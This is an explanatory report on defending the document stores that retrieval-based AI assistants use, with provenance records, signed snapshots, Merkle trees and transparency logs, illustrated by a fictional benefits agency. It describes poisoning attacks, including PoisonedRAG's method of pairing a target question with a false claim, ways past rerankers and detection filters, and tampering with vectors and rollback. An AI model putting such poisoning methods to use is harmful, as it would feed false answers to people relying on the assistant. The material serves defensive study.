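# Provenance records and signed read-only snapshots for the data that AI systems use

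## What data does a deployed AI system use, and how can it be tampered with?

Provenance records and signed snapshots help protect the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system relies on. A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, who added it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. A snapshot is a fixed copy of a collection of documents at one moment. A digital signature on the copy lets others check who approved it and whether it has changed.

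A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a large amount of text and then generates its own. Its knowledge goes out of date and covers little of any one organisation's business. Organisations therefore often add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software takes each question, searches a collection of documents called the corpus, and gives the model the passages that best match it. The model answers from those passages, so anyone who can change the corpus can change the answers without touching the model.

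An imaginary benefits agency has an assistant that answers the public's questions from 10,000 documents. Most are the agency's own leaflets and rate tables, but some come from local council websites, and partner charities can submit guides. The nearest real counterpart is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, which takes questions such as how much State Pension a person will get. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, officials think it could handle up to half the queries at call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day. A wrong passage in such a system could therefore reach many people.

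### From source to answer

One of the agency's documents is a council's page about a winter heating grant, which gives 31 March as the last day to claim. The page enters the agency's own store at a step called ingestion, when a program fetches it, strips out the menus and saves the text. Filtering usually happens at this step too. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in an October 2025 record of the chatbot that about 100,000 remain after filters remove document types that are likely to hold personal data or are otherwise unsuitable.

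A program then splits the text into passages, because a whole document covers too many topics to match well against one question. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes splitting pages at their headings so that each passage covers one subject. The chatbot's 100,000 pages make roughly 700,000 passages. At that ratio, the benefits agency would have about 70,000 passages, one of which would contain the heating grant deadline under a heading like "When to claim".

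Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. The agency keeps the vectors in a searchable index that links each one to its passage. The deadline is now stored both as a sentence that staff can read and as a list of numbers that no one can check by eye.

Suppose a claimant asks whether it is too late to apply in April. The system turns the question into a vector as well and compares it with those in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T for a question Q as

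S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the models that encode the question and the passage, and Sim measures how close two vectors are, for example by their dot product. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores, often five. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads question and passage together and reorders the candidates. GOV.UK Chat weights its results by facts about each document, to favour current and relevant guidance.

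Finally, the software puts the question and the chosen passages into the model's input, with an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model writes that the deadline was 31 March, and the assistant lists the page it used so that the claimant can check. That list helps much less if somebody has altered the page. GOV.UK's publishing system sends the chatbot's index a message whenever someone publishes or updates a page, so a bad edit can reach the index as quickly as a good one.

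### How long a bad entry lasts

Poisoning means placing false or malicious content in data so that an AI system behaves as the attacker wants. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the word is too loose by itself because it covers attacks on quite different stores of data. The agency's concern is how long the damage lasts and what it takes to remove it.

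Training data is the text the model learned from. Training spreads the influence of that text over billions of numerical settings, so deleting a false document afterwards does not change the model. The document's effect lasts until the developer retrains or corrects the model, or the agency switches to another one. Most agencies take no part in training. The GOV.UK Chat team, for example, uses a model from the American company Anthropic and does no training of its own.

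Retrieval data, meaning the corpus and its index, is far easier to repair. A false passage does harm only when a search retrieves it, and it stops affecting new answers once the agency deletes the passage and its vector. But someone must first identify the false passage, and if the source still contains the false text, the next ingestion will bring it back.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps using other software, may also have a memory, where it keeps notes from earlier conversations to consult later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a poisoned note can affect later sessions. Removing it may mean tracing whatever the agent has since written based on it.

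### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing "31 March" to "30 April" in the heating-grant page produces a completely different result. If a file's hash matches the one the agency recorded last month, the file is unchanged, as long as nobody has broken the hash function. A hash does not identify who wrote the file. It also doesn't protect against tampering if it is stored unprotected beside the file, because anyone who alters the file can replace the hash too.

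A digital signature ties data to a signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the data's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, this assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, according to *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* by Chen, Moody and colleagues. All of this holds only while the private key stays private and nobody breaks the mathematics behind the scheme. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers report using an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, although the attack affected no system in production. A signature also does not show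 that the content is true, so if an official signs a page with the wrong deadline, the signature will still pass the check.

People can add entries to an append-only log, but they cannot alter or remove entries without detection. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker could rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside should keep a copy of the latest hash. The log then proves what people recorded and in what order, but not that the entries were true or that people recorded everything they did.

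### Four attackers

Zou and colleagues give several examples of people who could plant false text: someone who edits Wikipedia, the owner of a malicious website, and an insider at a company. The choice of defence depends on what each of them can change.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls a source | Pages that the agency will later copy | Someone with a login to a council's website |
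| Contributor | New documents, through the normal route for submissions | A volunteer at a partner charity |
| Insider who may sign | The content that the agency approves as genuine | A publishing officer who holds the signing key |
| Index writer | Passages and vectors in the running system | A contractor with the database password |

The outsider has no access to the agency's systems, so the attack works only if ingestion picks up the false page. A contributor has more access but can normally be identified by name. The insider's changes pass every signature check, because the checks confirm only that the authorised person signed, and the insider is that person. Someone who can write to the index doesn't need to change any documents. That person could leave the text about the heating grant untouched and alter its vector, so that searches stop finding the right deadline. Attackers can also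 move between these positions, as when an outsider uses a stolen password to gain write access to the index.

### How little an attacker needs

*PoisonedRAG*, first released in February 2024, tests an attacker who can only add texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model that answers, and in the harder version of the test knows nothing about the search model either.

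A false text works only if the search retrieves it and the model repeats its claim. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. The first was the target question itself, which puts the text's vector close to the question's. The second was about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact. For the question of who runs OpenAI, the text said that Tim Cook had left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive. On one of the three question sets, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with both parts, 69% with only the false statement, and 3% with only the question.

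With five such texts per question, the attack produced the chosen answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of target questions, in corpora of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts respectively. The size of the corpus gave almost no protection, since the search filters out nearly all of it before passing text to the model. The set-up made the attack look more effective, because the system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received only false texts.

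Later attacks do not need that advantage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses one text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-text attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system answered correctly when not under attack. Depending on the question set, the best attack succeeded 91–99% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 69–91% against its GPT-5.5. It succeeded less often against the older GPT-4o, at 41–67%, so an agency cannot count on a newer model to solve the problem. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran a smaller test of 15 attack scenarios on five models. Success rates ranged from 46.7% (seven of 15) against GPT-5.3 to 93.3% (14 of 15) against Meta's Llama 4.

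Ordinary features of a system can make these attacks less successful. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on standard question sets, then repeated the tests after adding many more texts with the correct answer. On one set, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3%. The benefits agency would get less protection from this, because an agency tends to state a rule once, on one page, and a single correct passage is easy to outnumber. When Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker trained only on harmless text, PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from about 73% to between 32% and 35%. They then designed an attack that succeeded more often against the reranker.

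Purpose-built defences have had mixed results. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, a method that has the model weigh the passages against its own knowledge cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 9% on GPT-5.2, but only from 84% to 60% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. The method seems unlikely to help much with the heating grant, because few models will know one council's deadline. Filters designed to detect false passages may also be detecting quirks of the test. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every false text. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted that question and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the texts, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report the false alarm rate at the setting used, so readers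 cannot tell how many good documents the filter would discard.

Reported success rates can be too high because many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even in a reply that rejects it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored the same 100 questions in two ways. Word matching found the false answer in 60 replies both with and without one defence. When a second model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it. The paper also tested a detector that stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when the attacker had planted one passage, but none when there were five. Zou and colleagues checked their own figures by hand and got similar rates, so the original finding does not depend on the scoring rule. The percentages vary a good deal with the model, the corpus and the scorer, but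 there is now little doubt that a few texts can change an answer.

### Three promises

Most of these defences act after the false text has entered the store. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works, in which 42 attacks begin by poisoning the store and only four defences focus mainly on its integrity and provenance.

Measures at that earlier stage are meant to establish where data came from, detect changes to it, and prevent those changes. A provenance record should show which council's site the heating-grant page came from, on what date, and who approved adding it. A signed snapshot lets the agency check whether the page it uses today is the page it approved. A read-only retrieval store, meaning a corpus and index that the running assistant can search but not change, is supposed to keep an attacker from altering the data. The snapshot and the read-only store are both meant to guard against a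 contractor who has the database password. All three measures would miss an edit made to the council's page before the agency copied it, because the record of origin would be accurate and the text would not have changed since.

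## What do organisations record about each data source, and what must they record?

When someone suspects a document, staff can use its provenance record to find out which copy the agency took, which program fetched it and who let it in. Organisations also keep records to show that they may lawfully use the data. This second purpose has shaped much of the work on standards and laws, but a record that shows lawful use may be of little help after an attack.

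### A record for one document

The benefits agency saved text from the council's page on the winter heating grant. A useful record of that text might look like this (the names and numbers are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Source | "Winter heating grant" page on Northmere Council's website, with its full address |
| Ingested by | Council page fetcher, version 2.3, under its own account |
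| Time of ingestion | 3 November 2026, 02:14 UTC |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the saved text, beginning 9f2c41 |
| Licence | Open Government Licence, version 3.0 |
| Transformations | Page cleaner, version 1.8, removed the menus and footer |
| Approver | J. Okafor, benefits editor, 3 November 2026, 10:32 UTC |
| Parent record | 48212, the page exactly as fetched |

The parent record has its own hash, and having both hashes helps staff work out where a change happened. If the saved text wrongly gives the deadline as 30 April, they can open the page as fetched. If that page also has 30 April, the error came from the council's site. If it has 31 March, something inside the agency changed the date. This only works if the agency kept the fetched page, because staff can use a hash to check a copy but can't rebuild the page from it.

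The time of ingestion comes from the agency's own clock. Many web pages also carry a "last updated" date, which is worth recording too, but in a separate field, because anyone who controls the page can set it to anything.

Organisations can easily fill in some of these fields in ways that make them useless. If all programs and staff ingest documents under one shared account, the "ingested by" field is the same in every record and will not help anyone find the volunteer who submitted a bad guide. Similarly, if an editor approves 500 pages with one click without reading them, the approver field is accurate but does not show that anyone checked the pages. It would be better to record that a page went in automatically because its source was on an allowed list, so that nobody later mistakes the entry for a human check.

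If the agency records the name, version and settings of the program that transformed the data, a colleague can run the step again and compare the hashes. This works when the program always produces the same output from the same input. A language model that tidies up or translates a page may word it differently each time, so the agency has to keep the output itself, along with the instructions it gave the model.

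The agency records the licence because it needs permission to copy the council's text and republish parts of it in answers. The licence does not protect against tampering.

### Passages, vectors and summaries

The assistant searches passages, so a record of the whole document doesn't identify the specific text that the model receives. Each passage needs its own short record containing the parent record's number, the passage's position in the page, the passage's hash and the version of the program that split the text.

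A vector is harder to trace because it can't contain its source, and only a label stored beside it in the database links it to the page. A good record for the vector includes the embedding model's name and version, and the hash of the passage from which the model computed the vector. If someone later edits the passage without updating the vector, the recorded hash will no longer match the passage's current hash, so staff can tell that the vector is out of date.

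A summary can draw on many sources, and its record should list all of them. If the agency has a language model condense 40 councils' pages into a guide to winter payments, the guide's record should list every page. Otherwise staff can remove a page that gives a false deadline without realising that the guide still repeats it.

Together these records form a network with arrows from each item to everything made from it. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe provenance as a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of this kind whose arrows never form a loop. Staff can follow it backwards from a wrong answer to a page, or forwards from a bad page to everything derived from it.

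These records take up little storage. If the agency keeps two records for each of the 10,000 documents (one for the original and one for the saved text) and two for each of the 70,000 passages (one for the text and one for the vector), it holds 160,000 records. At a kilobyte each, they take up 160 megabytes.

Records are more likely to go missing where one program hands data to another. A developer may write a splitting step that passes on only the text and the page title. A staff member may paste a paragraph from a council's page into an agency leaflet, which makes the agency the apparent source. When the agency changes its embedding model, it has to recompute every vector, and it may do so from an export that contains only text. An update can also overwrite the old record, so nobody can tell what the assistant was using last March.

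The link between an answer and its source page is more likely to survive, because users see it. An assistant that lists the page behind each answer must keep at least the page's address with every passage. But the address leads to the current version of the page. If the council has since corrected the deadline, a claimant who follows the link finds the right date and cannot see what the assistant read. The agency needs the hash and its own copy of the page to show that.

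### The main formats

An agency could define its own fields, which may be enough for internal use. Shared formats matter when data passes between organisations or between programs from different makers.

The most general is PROV, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance in terms of the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. In the example, the fetched page and the saved text are entities, cleaning is an activity, and the editor is an agent, PROV's term for whoever bears responsibility. PROV can also express that one entity derives from another, which covers the parent record. A PROV bundle can record the provenance of a provenance record itself, so the agency can note who wrote record 48213 as well as who fetched the page. The model's six components do not include signatures,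 so an organisation that wants protection against forgery has to add them.

Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, borrows PROV's vocabulary. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains the format, requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator and publication date, plus a list of the dataset's files. Provenance is optional, and publishers can attach it to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example is a set of labelled pictures in which every label includes the name of the person who wrote it. The agency could use the same method to record who approved each passage.

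Hashes are also optional in Croissant, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets that have versions. The "SHA-256" values in the specification's opening example have 32 characters instead of 64, perhaps to save space, so software that checked them would reject the example's two files. The required and recommended properties don't include a signature, so they don't protect the hashes from tampering.

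A draft standard at OASIS, another standards body, concentrates on permission. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, wrote the first version. The OASIS version became a committee draft on 7 May 2026, and OASIS asked for comments by 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The committee is small, and six members voted for the draft, one more than the motion needed (OASIS, 2026).

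Judging by the fields in the Alliance's version, its members cared most about how data may be used. A diagram in OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025) divides the fields into three branches. The source branch has one entry, the issuer. The provenance branch has five, including where the data originated and how it was generated. The use branch has twelve, including consents, copyright, patents and the places where a holder may or may not store the data. The balance is similar in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, where Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee, lists eight metadata areas behind the standard. Half of them are legal rights, privacy, intended use and restrictions. Neither the diagram nor Bobbit's list has an entry for a hash, an approver or a signature. These fields would be valuable to a company that buys data, but an investigator trying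 to work out who changed a deadline would find little beyond the issuer and the data's history.

A bill of materials is an inventory of the parts of a software product, and an AI bill of materials extends it to models and datasets. It is meant to let an organisation find out quickly whether it uses a component that has turned out to be bad. *Data Provenance*, a short page of advice from the American research institute RAND, lists one such format, CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, among its off-the-shelf tools. A benefits agency's inventory would probably have one line for the whole corpus, which is too coarse to trace a passage. The inventory may also be unsigned. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that files in version 2.3 of SPDX, another widely used format, are unsigned. SPDX has since moved to version 3.

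Stokes and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, had already built signatures into an early design called VAMP in 2021. They adapted it from a system for authenticating news photographs and video, and kept the metadata fields almost unchanged. Under VAMP, the creator of a dataset computes its hash, or one hash for each fixed-length chunk if the dataset is large. The creator puts the hashes in a metadata file called a manifest, signs the manifest and uploads it to a service, which enters the manifest or its hash in an append-only log and returns a receipt. Before training a model, the developer checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. The finished model also gets a manifest, so that a user can check the model and trace it back to its data.

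Stokes and colleagues write that if the hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". This is true only in the sense that nobody has altered them since they were signed.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a similar scheme, best known for labelling pictures. Its signed labels, called Content Credentials, can also cover datasets. A picture file can contain its own credential, but a text dataset usually can't, so the credential goes in a separate file beside it. If a dataset has many files, one top-level credential can list the address and hash of each. It can also list "ingredients", which serve the same purpose as parent records. The agency would have one signed list of 10,000 documents, some of which might have their own credentials.

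| Format | What it mainly records | Smallest item it can describe | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | What came from what, through which activity, and who was responsible | Anything | Not among its six components |
| Croissant 1.1 | Files, structure and licence, with optional hashes and provenance | A single value | None among its required or recommended properties |
| Data & Trust Alliance version of the OASIS standard | Issuer, origin and permitted uses | Usually a dataset | No field in the 2025 diagram |
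| AI bill of materials | The software, models and datasets in a system | Usually a component | None in SPDX 2.3, but a separate signature can cover the file |
| VAMP | Hashes, publisher and links to earlier objects | A dataset or a chunk of one | Yes |
| C2PA credential | Hashes, signer and ingredients | A file | Yes |

No single one of these formats would meet the agency's needs. The formats that describe origins in most detail do not handle signing themselves, and the signed formats work most naturally with whole files, while the assistant works with passages. The agency could sensibly record PROV's relations in its own database, down to the passage, and sign the entries. It could then export a Croissant description if it ever shared the corpus.

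### What the security agencies recommend

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, gives the fullest official advice on protecting the records themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

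The agencies recommend a signed, append-only provenance database so that no single person or organisation can manipulate the data without detection. At the benefits agency, the contractor with the database password could still add a false entry, but the earlier entry would remain and contradict it.

The advice on revisions is stricter than most of the formats provide for. The original data should carry a signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign each revision. The agencies suggest using signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers and certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for who owns each public key. If someone changes an item for lasting use, for instance by cropping a picture, the changed version should be added as a new entry with a note of the change, and the old entry should stay.

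An editor who rewrites a leaflet twice a year can sign each revision by hand, but a program that cleans thousands of pages overnight would need its own key. Anyone who took over the program could then sign whatever they wanted. The agency would at least know which program had signed, and could limit the key to one kind of change, so that a page-cleaning program could not approve documents.

NSA and its partners also advise developers to verify the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. Stopping is the right response for training, because a model that has learned from bad data is hard to repair. An assistant already answering the public can't always stop, so the closest equivalent for the agency running it would be to refuse the new data and keep using the last version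 that passed.

The guidance recommends an append-only database only "where feasible", because an organisation may need to delete old material. It also recommends that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier who never looked for any could sign it in good faith.

### What the law requires

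Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must manage the data used for training, validation and testing. They must pay attention to how they collected the data, where it originated and how they prepared it, for example by labelling or cleaning. The technical documentation must include information on the provenance of training datasets. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically while they run, and Article 19 generally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

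None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Steptoe (2026), a regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. The European Union said in the regulation's preamble that it postponed the duties because standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the rules were behind schedule. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements if its design does not change significantly.

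An agency in an EU country would first have to work out whether its assistant is high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. That covers an assistant that assesses claims, but probably not one that only explains the rules. Even if the assistant is high-risk, the duties do not fit retrieval very well. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data, and it is not obvious that the documents an assistant retrieves count as any of these. Article 12 leaves most of the contents of the logs open, and requires them to record the reference database only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A benefits agency could therefore meet its logging duty without recording which version of which passage an answer was based on, though it would be unwise to leave that out.

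Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind an agency would buy from a company like Anthropic, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. That duty has applied since August 2025, and Steptoe notes that the 2026 changes did not defer the obligations on general-purpose models.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022, according to Goodwin (2026), another law firm. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), which quotes the law. These include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according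 to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the US Constitution. The company also claims that information about its training data is a trade secret, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. The judge found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in July, summarised in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*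 (2026), which argues that large companies hold too much control over information about how their systems work. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The dispute is about what the public may see and has little bearing on how good a company's internal records are, because a developer can keep a signed record for every document without showing it to anyone. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of their drawings. The summary might name a dataset and a period of collection, which gives the illustrator somewhere to look, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A public summary also lacks the detail needed by an agency worried about poisoned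 training data. It can show that a developer used a certain dataset, but not which copy, or whether anyone had changed it.

Neither law mentions hashes or signatures in its rules on describing data, so an organisation could comply with both using documents that any administrator can edit.

### What organisations do in practice

The largest adoption figure comes from MLCommons (2026), which counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the main sites where developers share datasets, both embed it. The count shows that the format is widely used, but it is much weaker evidence that datasets record provenance. The version that added PROV's vocabulary appeared only on 29 January 2026, and the count dates from February, so most of those descriptions were probably written for the older version. A site can also generate a description from documentation it already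 holds, so the person who made the dataset may have entered nothing new. MLCommons does not report how many of the 700,000 have their provenance fields filled in. It does name one important user of the new version, Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web are a common source of training data.

The evidence for the Data & Trust Alliance's standard comes from organisations that helped to make it. IBM, which co-created the standard, reports testing it in its data clearance process, where staff document a dataset's lineage and decide whether the company may use it. IBM wanted to handle a growing number of requests more quickly and accurately. So at least one large company routinely keeps such records and has a commercial reason to. IBM also describes its Granite models as among the world's most transparent, but this is a company's claim about its own product. OASIS says the Alliance's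 framework has been integrated into Hugging Face's model cards, the pages that describe models on the site, but many people leave the fields on such forms blank.

CAIDP states that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with California's law, but this statement is not an audit of what they have published. Britain's public record for GOV.UK Chat does describe the corpus and the filters, but only for the chatbot as a whole, so a reader could not use it to trace a single passage to its source.

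None of these accounts shows how many organisations record a hash and an approver for each document, or how often an outside check would find the records correct. An agency choosing a supplier can spot-check the supplier's records by picking a passage from its index and asking to see every record between that passage and the original page, including the copy of the page that the supplier took at the time.

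## How is a snapshot of a corpus signed and checked?

A provenance record covers one document or passage, but the benefits agency also needs to know that the 10,000 documents its assistant uses are the ones an official approved, with none swapped, added or missing. One signature on a fixed copy of the whole corpus can show this. The publisher builds and signs the copy, and the verifier checks it before use. At the agency, the publisher might be the content team, and the verifier might be a small program on the assistant's server.

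### From files to a signature

The publisher first settles the exact contents of the files. If a program copies the corpus while ingestion is running, it may pick up this year's rate table along with last year's explanatory leaflet, a combination that no editor approved. The publisher can avoid this by pausing ingestion or by copying from a single saved state of the database. It must also choose conventions such as how files mark the end of a line. If a program re-saves a page with different line endings, the hash changes even though the words don't, and the verifier will then report tampering that never happened.

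The copy should contain everything the search uses, which means the documents, passages, vectors and index. Adding the provenance records takes few resources and keeps them with the data they describe.

Next, the publisher computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, along with facts about the snapshot as a whole. The agency's manifest might look like this (the details are fictional):

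| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Public benefits guidance | Stops someone from passing off another team's signed corpus as this one |
| Sequence number | 212 | Shows which snapshot is newer |
| Created | 4 November 2026, 03:00 UTC | Helps investigators later |
| Expires | 18 November 2026, 03:00 UTC | Limits how long an old copy stays in use |
| Files | Name, length and SHA-256 hash of each | Reveals any change, addition or removal |
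| Embedding model | Name, version and number of dimensions | Shows whether the assistant can use the vectors |
| Previous snapshot | Hash of manifest 211 | Links the snapshots into a chain |
| Signing key | Identifier of the content team's key | Tells the verifier which key to use |

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) also propose that the publisher record where the sources came from, how it split the text and how it built the index. If an assistant refuses to answer when no passage is close enough to the question, the manifest should identify the data that the publisher used to set the cut-off, because a cut-off that suits one corpus may not suit another.

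The publisher then signs the manifest. This one signature protects every file, because an altered file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

The private key should be on a different machine from the one that builds the snapshot, so that an attacker who breaks into the build server does not also get the key. This gives little protection if the signing machine signs whatever the build server sends it, so someone should compare the new manifest with the last one before signing. If 40 of the 10,000 hashes have changed overnight, an editor can look through those 40 pages.

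The NSA and its partners advise organisations to also sign a dataset earlier, when they ingest it. With both signatures, an organisation can tell whether a page changed after it arrived and before the snapshot was built.

On the assistant's server, the verifier checks the manifest's signature first, then the facts in the manifest, then the hash of every file. No program should open the files until these checks pass, because a malicious file may exploit a bug in the software that reads it.

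### A Merkle tree with four documents

A list of 10,000 hashes takes up 320 kilobytes, which any server can handle. For larger collections, or to let someone check a single document, the publisher can combine the hashes into a Merkle tree. Suppose the corpus has four documents: a pension leaflet (D1), a rate table (D2), the council's heating-grant page (D3) and a charity's guide (D4).

```
            root
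          /      \
       h12        h34
      /   \      /   \
    h1     h2  h3     h4
    |      |   |      |
    D1     D2  D3     D4
```

The publisher hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end:

- h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), h3 = H(D3), h4 = H(D4)
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
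- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The manifest only needs to contain the root. If someone changes the deadline in D3 from 31 March to 30 April, h3 changes, which changes h34 and therefore the root. The other four hashes (h1, h2, h4 and h12) stay the same.

Someone who has only the heating-grant page needs two more hashes, h4 and h12, to check that the page belongs to the signed set. They compute h3 from the page, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine h12 with h34 to get the root, and compare the result with the root in the signed manifest. To pass off an altered page, an attacker would have to find other inputs that produce the same hashes, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-256.

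Each doubling of the collection adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof takes two hashes for a collection of four documents, three for eight, and about log₂ n for n. For one document in a collection of a million, the proof takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The full list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes.

Real designs add a marker to each hash input to show whether it is a document or a pair of hashes. Without the marker, an attacker could present the 64 bytes of h1 ‖ h2 as a document, and the proof would succeed. The publisher should also hash each document's name with its contents, so that nobody can present the 2025 rate table as the 2026 one.

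The tree is of little use to the assistant's server, which holds all the files, but it would help more in a dispute. If a claimant says that the assistant gave the wrong deadline, the agency can give a tribunal the page and 14 hashes, and the tribunal can confirm that the page was in November's snapshot without seeing the other 9,999 documents. The tribunal would still need the whole set to check that no other page in the snapshot gave a different deadline.

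### Publishing the signature in a transparency log

After signing, the publisher can enter the manifest's hash and signature in a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can inspect. The best-known ones record the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The publisher's entry contains only the hash and signature, so the corpus stays private. The log's operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, regularly signs its root, and sends the publisher a short proof that its entry is in the tree. The publisher distributes this proof with the snapshot, so the verifier can reject any snapshot that arrives without one.

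Even with the log, a thief who has the agency's key can sign a false snapshot. But verifiers will accept it only if it is in the log, where the agency's staff can see a snapshot number 213 that they did not make. This helps only if someone checks the log often, because an assistant may load the false snapshot within minutes of its publication.

A log also makes it harder to give different users different data. If two offices hold different snapshots both numbered 212, the log will contain two entries with that number. A dishonest operator could still show each office a different tree. To catch this, users or independent witnesses compare the roots they received and ask for a proof that each new tree contains all of the previous one. An offline device can check the proof that came with its update, but it can't make these comparisons.

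### Why a valid signature is not enough

Last November's snapshot still passes its signature and hash checks today, though it contains last year's heating-grant deadline. An attacker who can replace files on the download server can therefore put the old snapshot back without the signing key, which is called a rollback attack. An old snapshot can also come back into use by accident, when a technician restores a server from a backup or takes a device out of a drawer after a year.

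An attacker may also hold updates back. Suppose the council brings the deadline forward to 28 February and the agency issues a corrected snapshot, but someone who controls the network blocks the download. The assistant's copy is genuine and is the newest one it has received, so the assistant cannot detect the missing update by comparing version numbers.

If a publishing officer loses a laptop with a signing key on it, the agency revokes the key by telling verifiers to stop accepting it. Whoever obtains the key can still make signatures that are mathematically as valid as the officer's, so a verifier that has not received the instruction, or applies it wrongly, will accept them.

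Finally, a snapshot can be genuine and current but useless to the assistant that loads it. Search works only if the same embedding model encodes the questions and the passages. If the publisher has moved to a new model and the assistant still uses the old one, the distances between question and passage vectors are meaningless. When both models produce vectors of the same length, the software may not report an error. Recording only the model's name may not prevent this, because settings such as the maximum passage length also affect the vectors. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) recommends putting these settings in the signed manifest along with the model's exact revision.

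### The Update Framework

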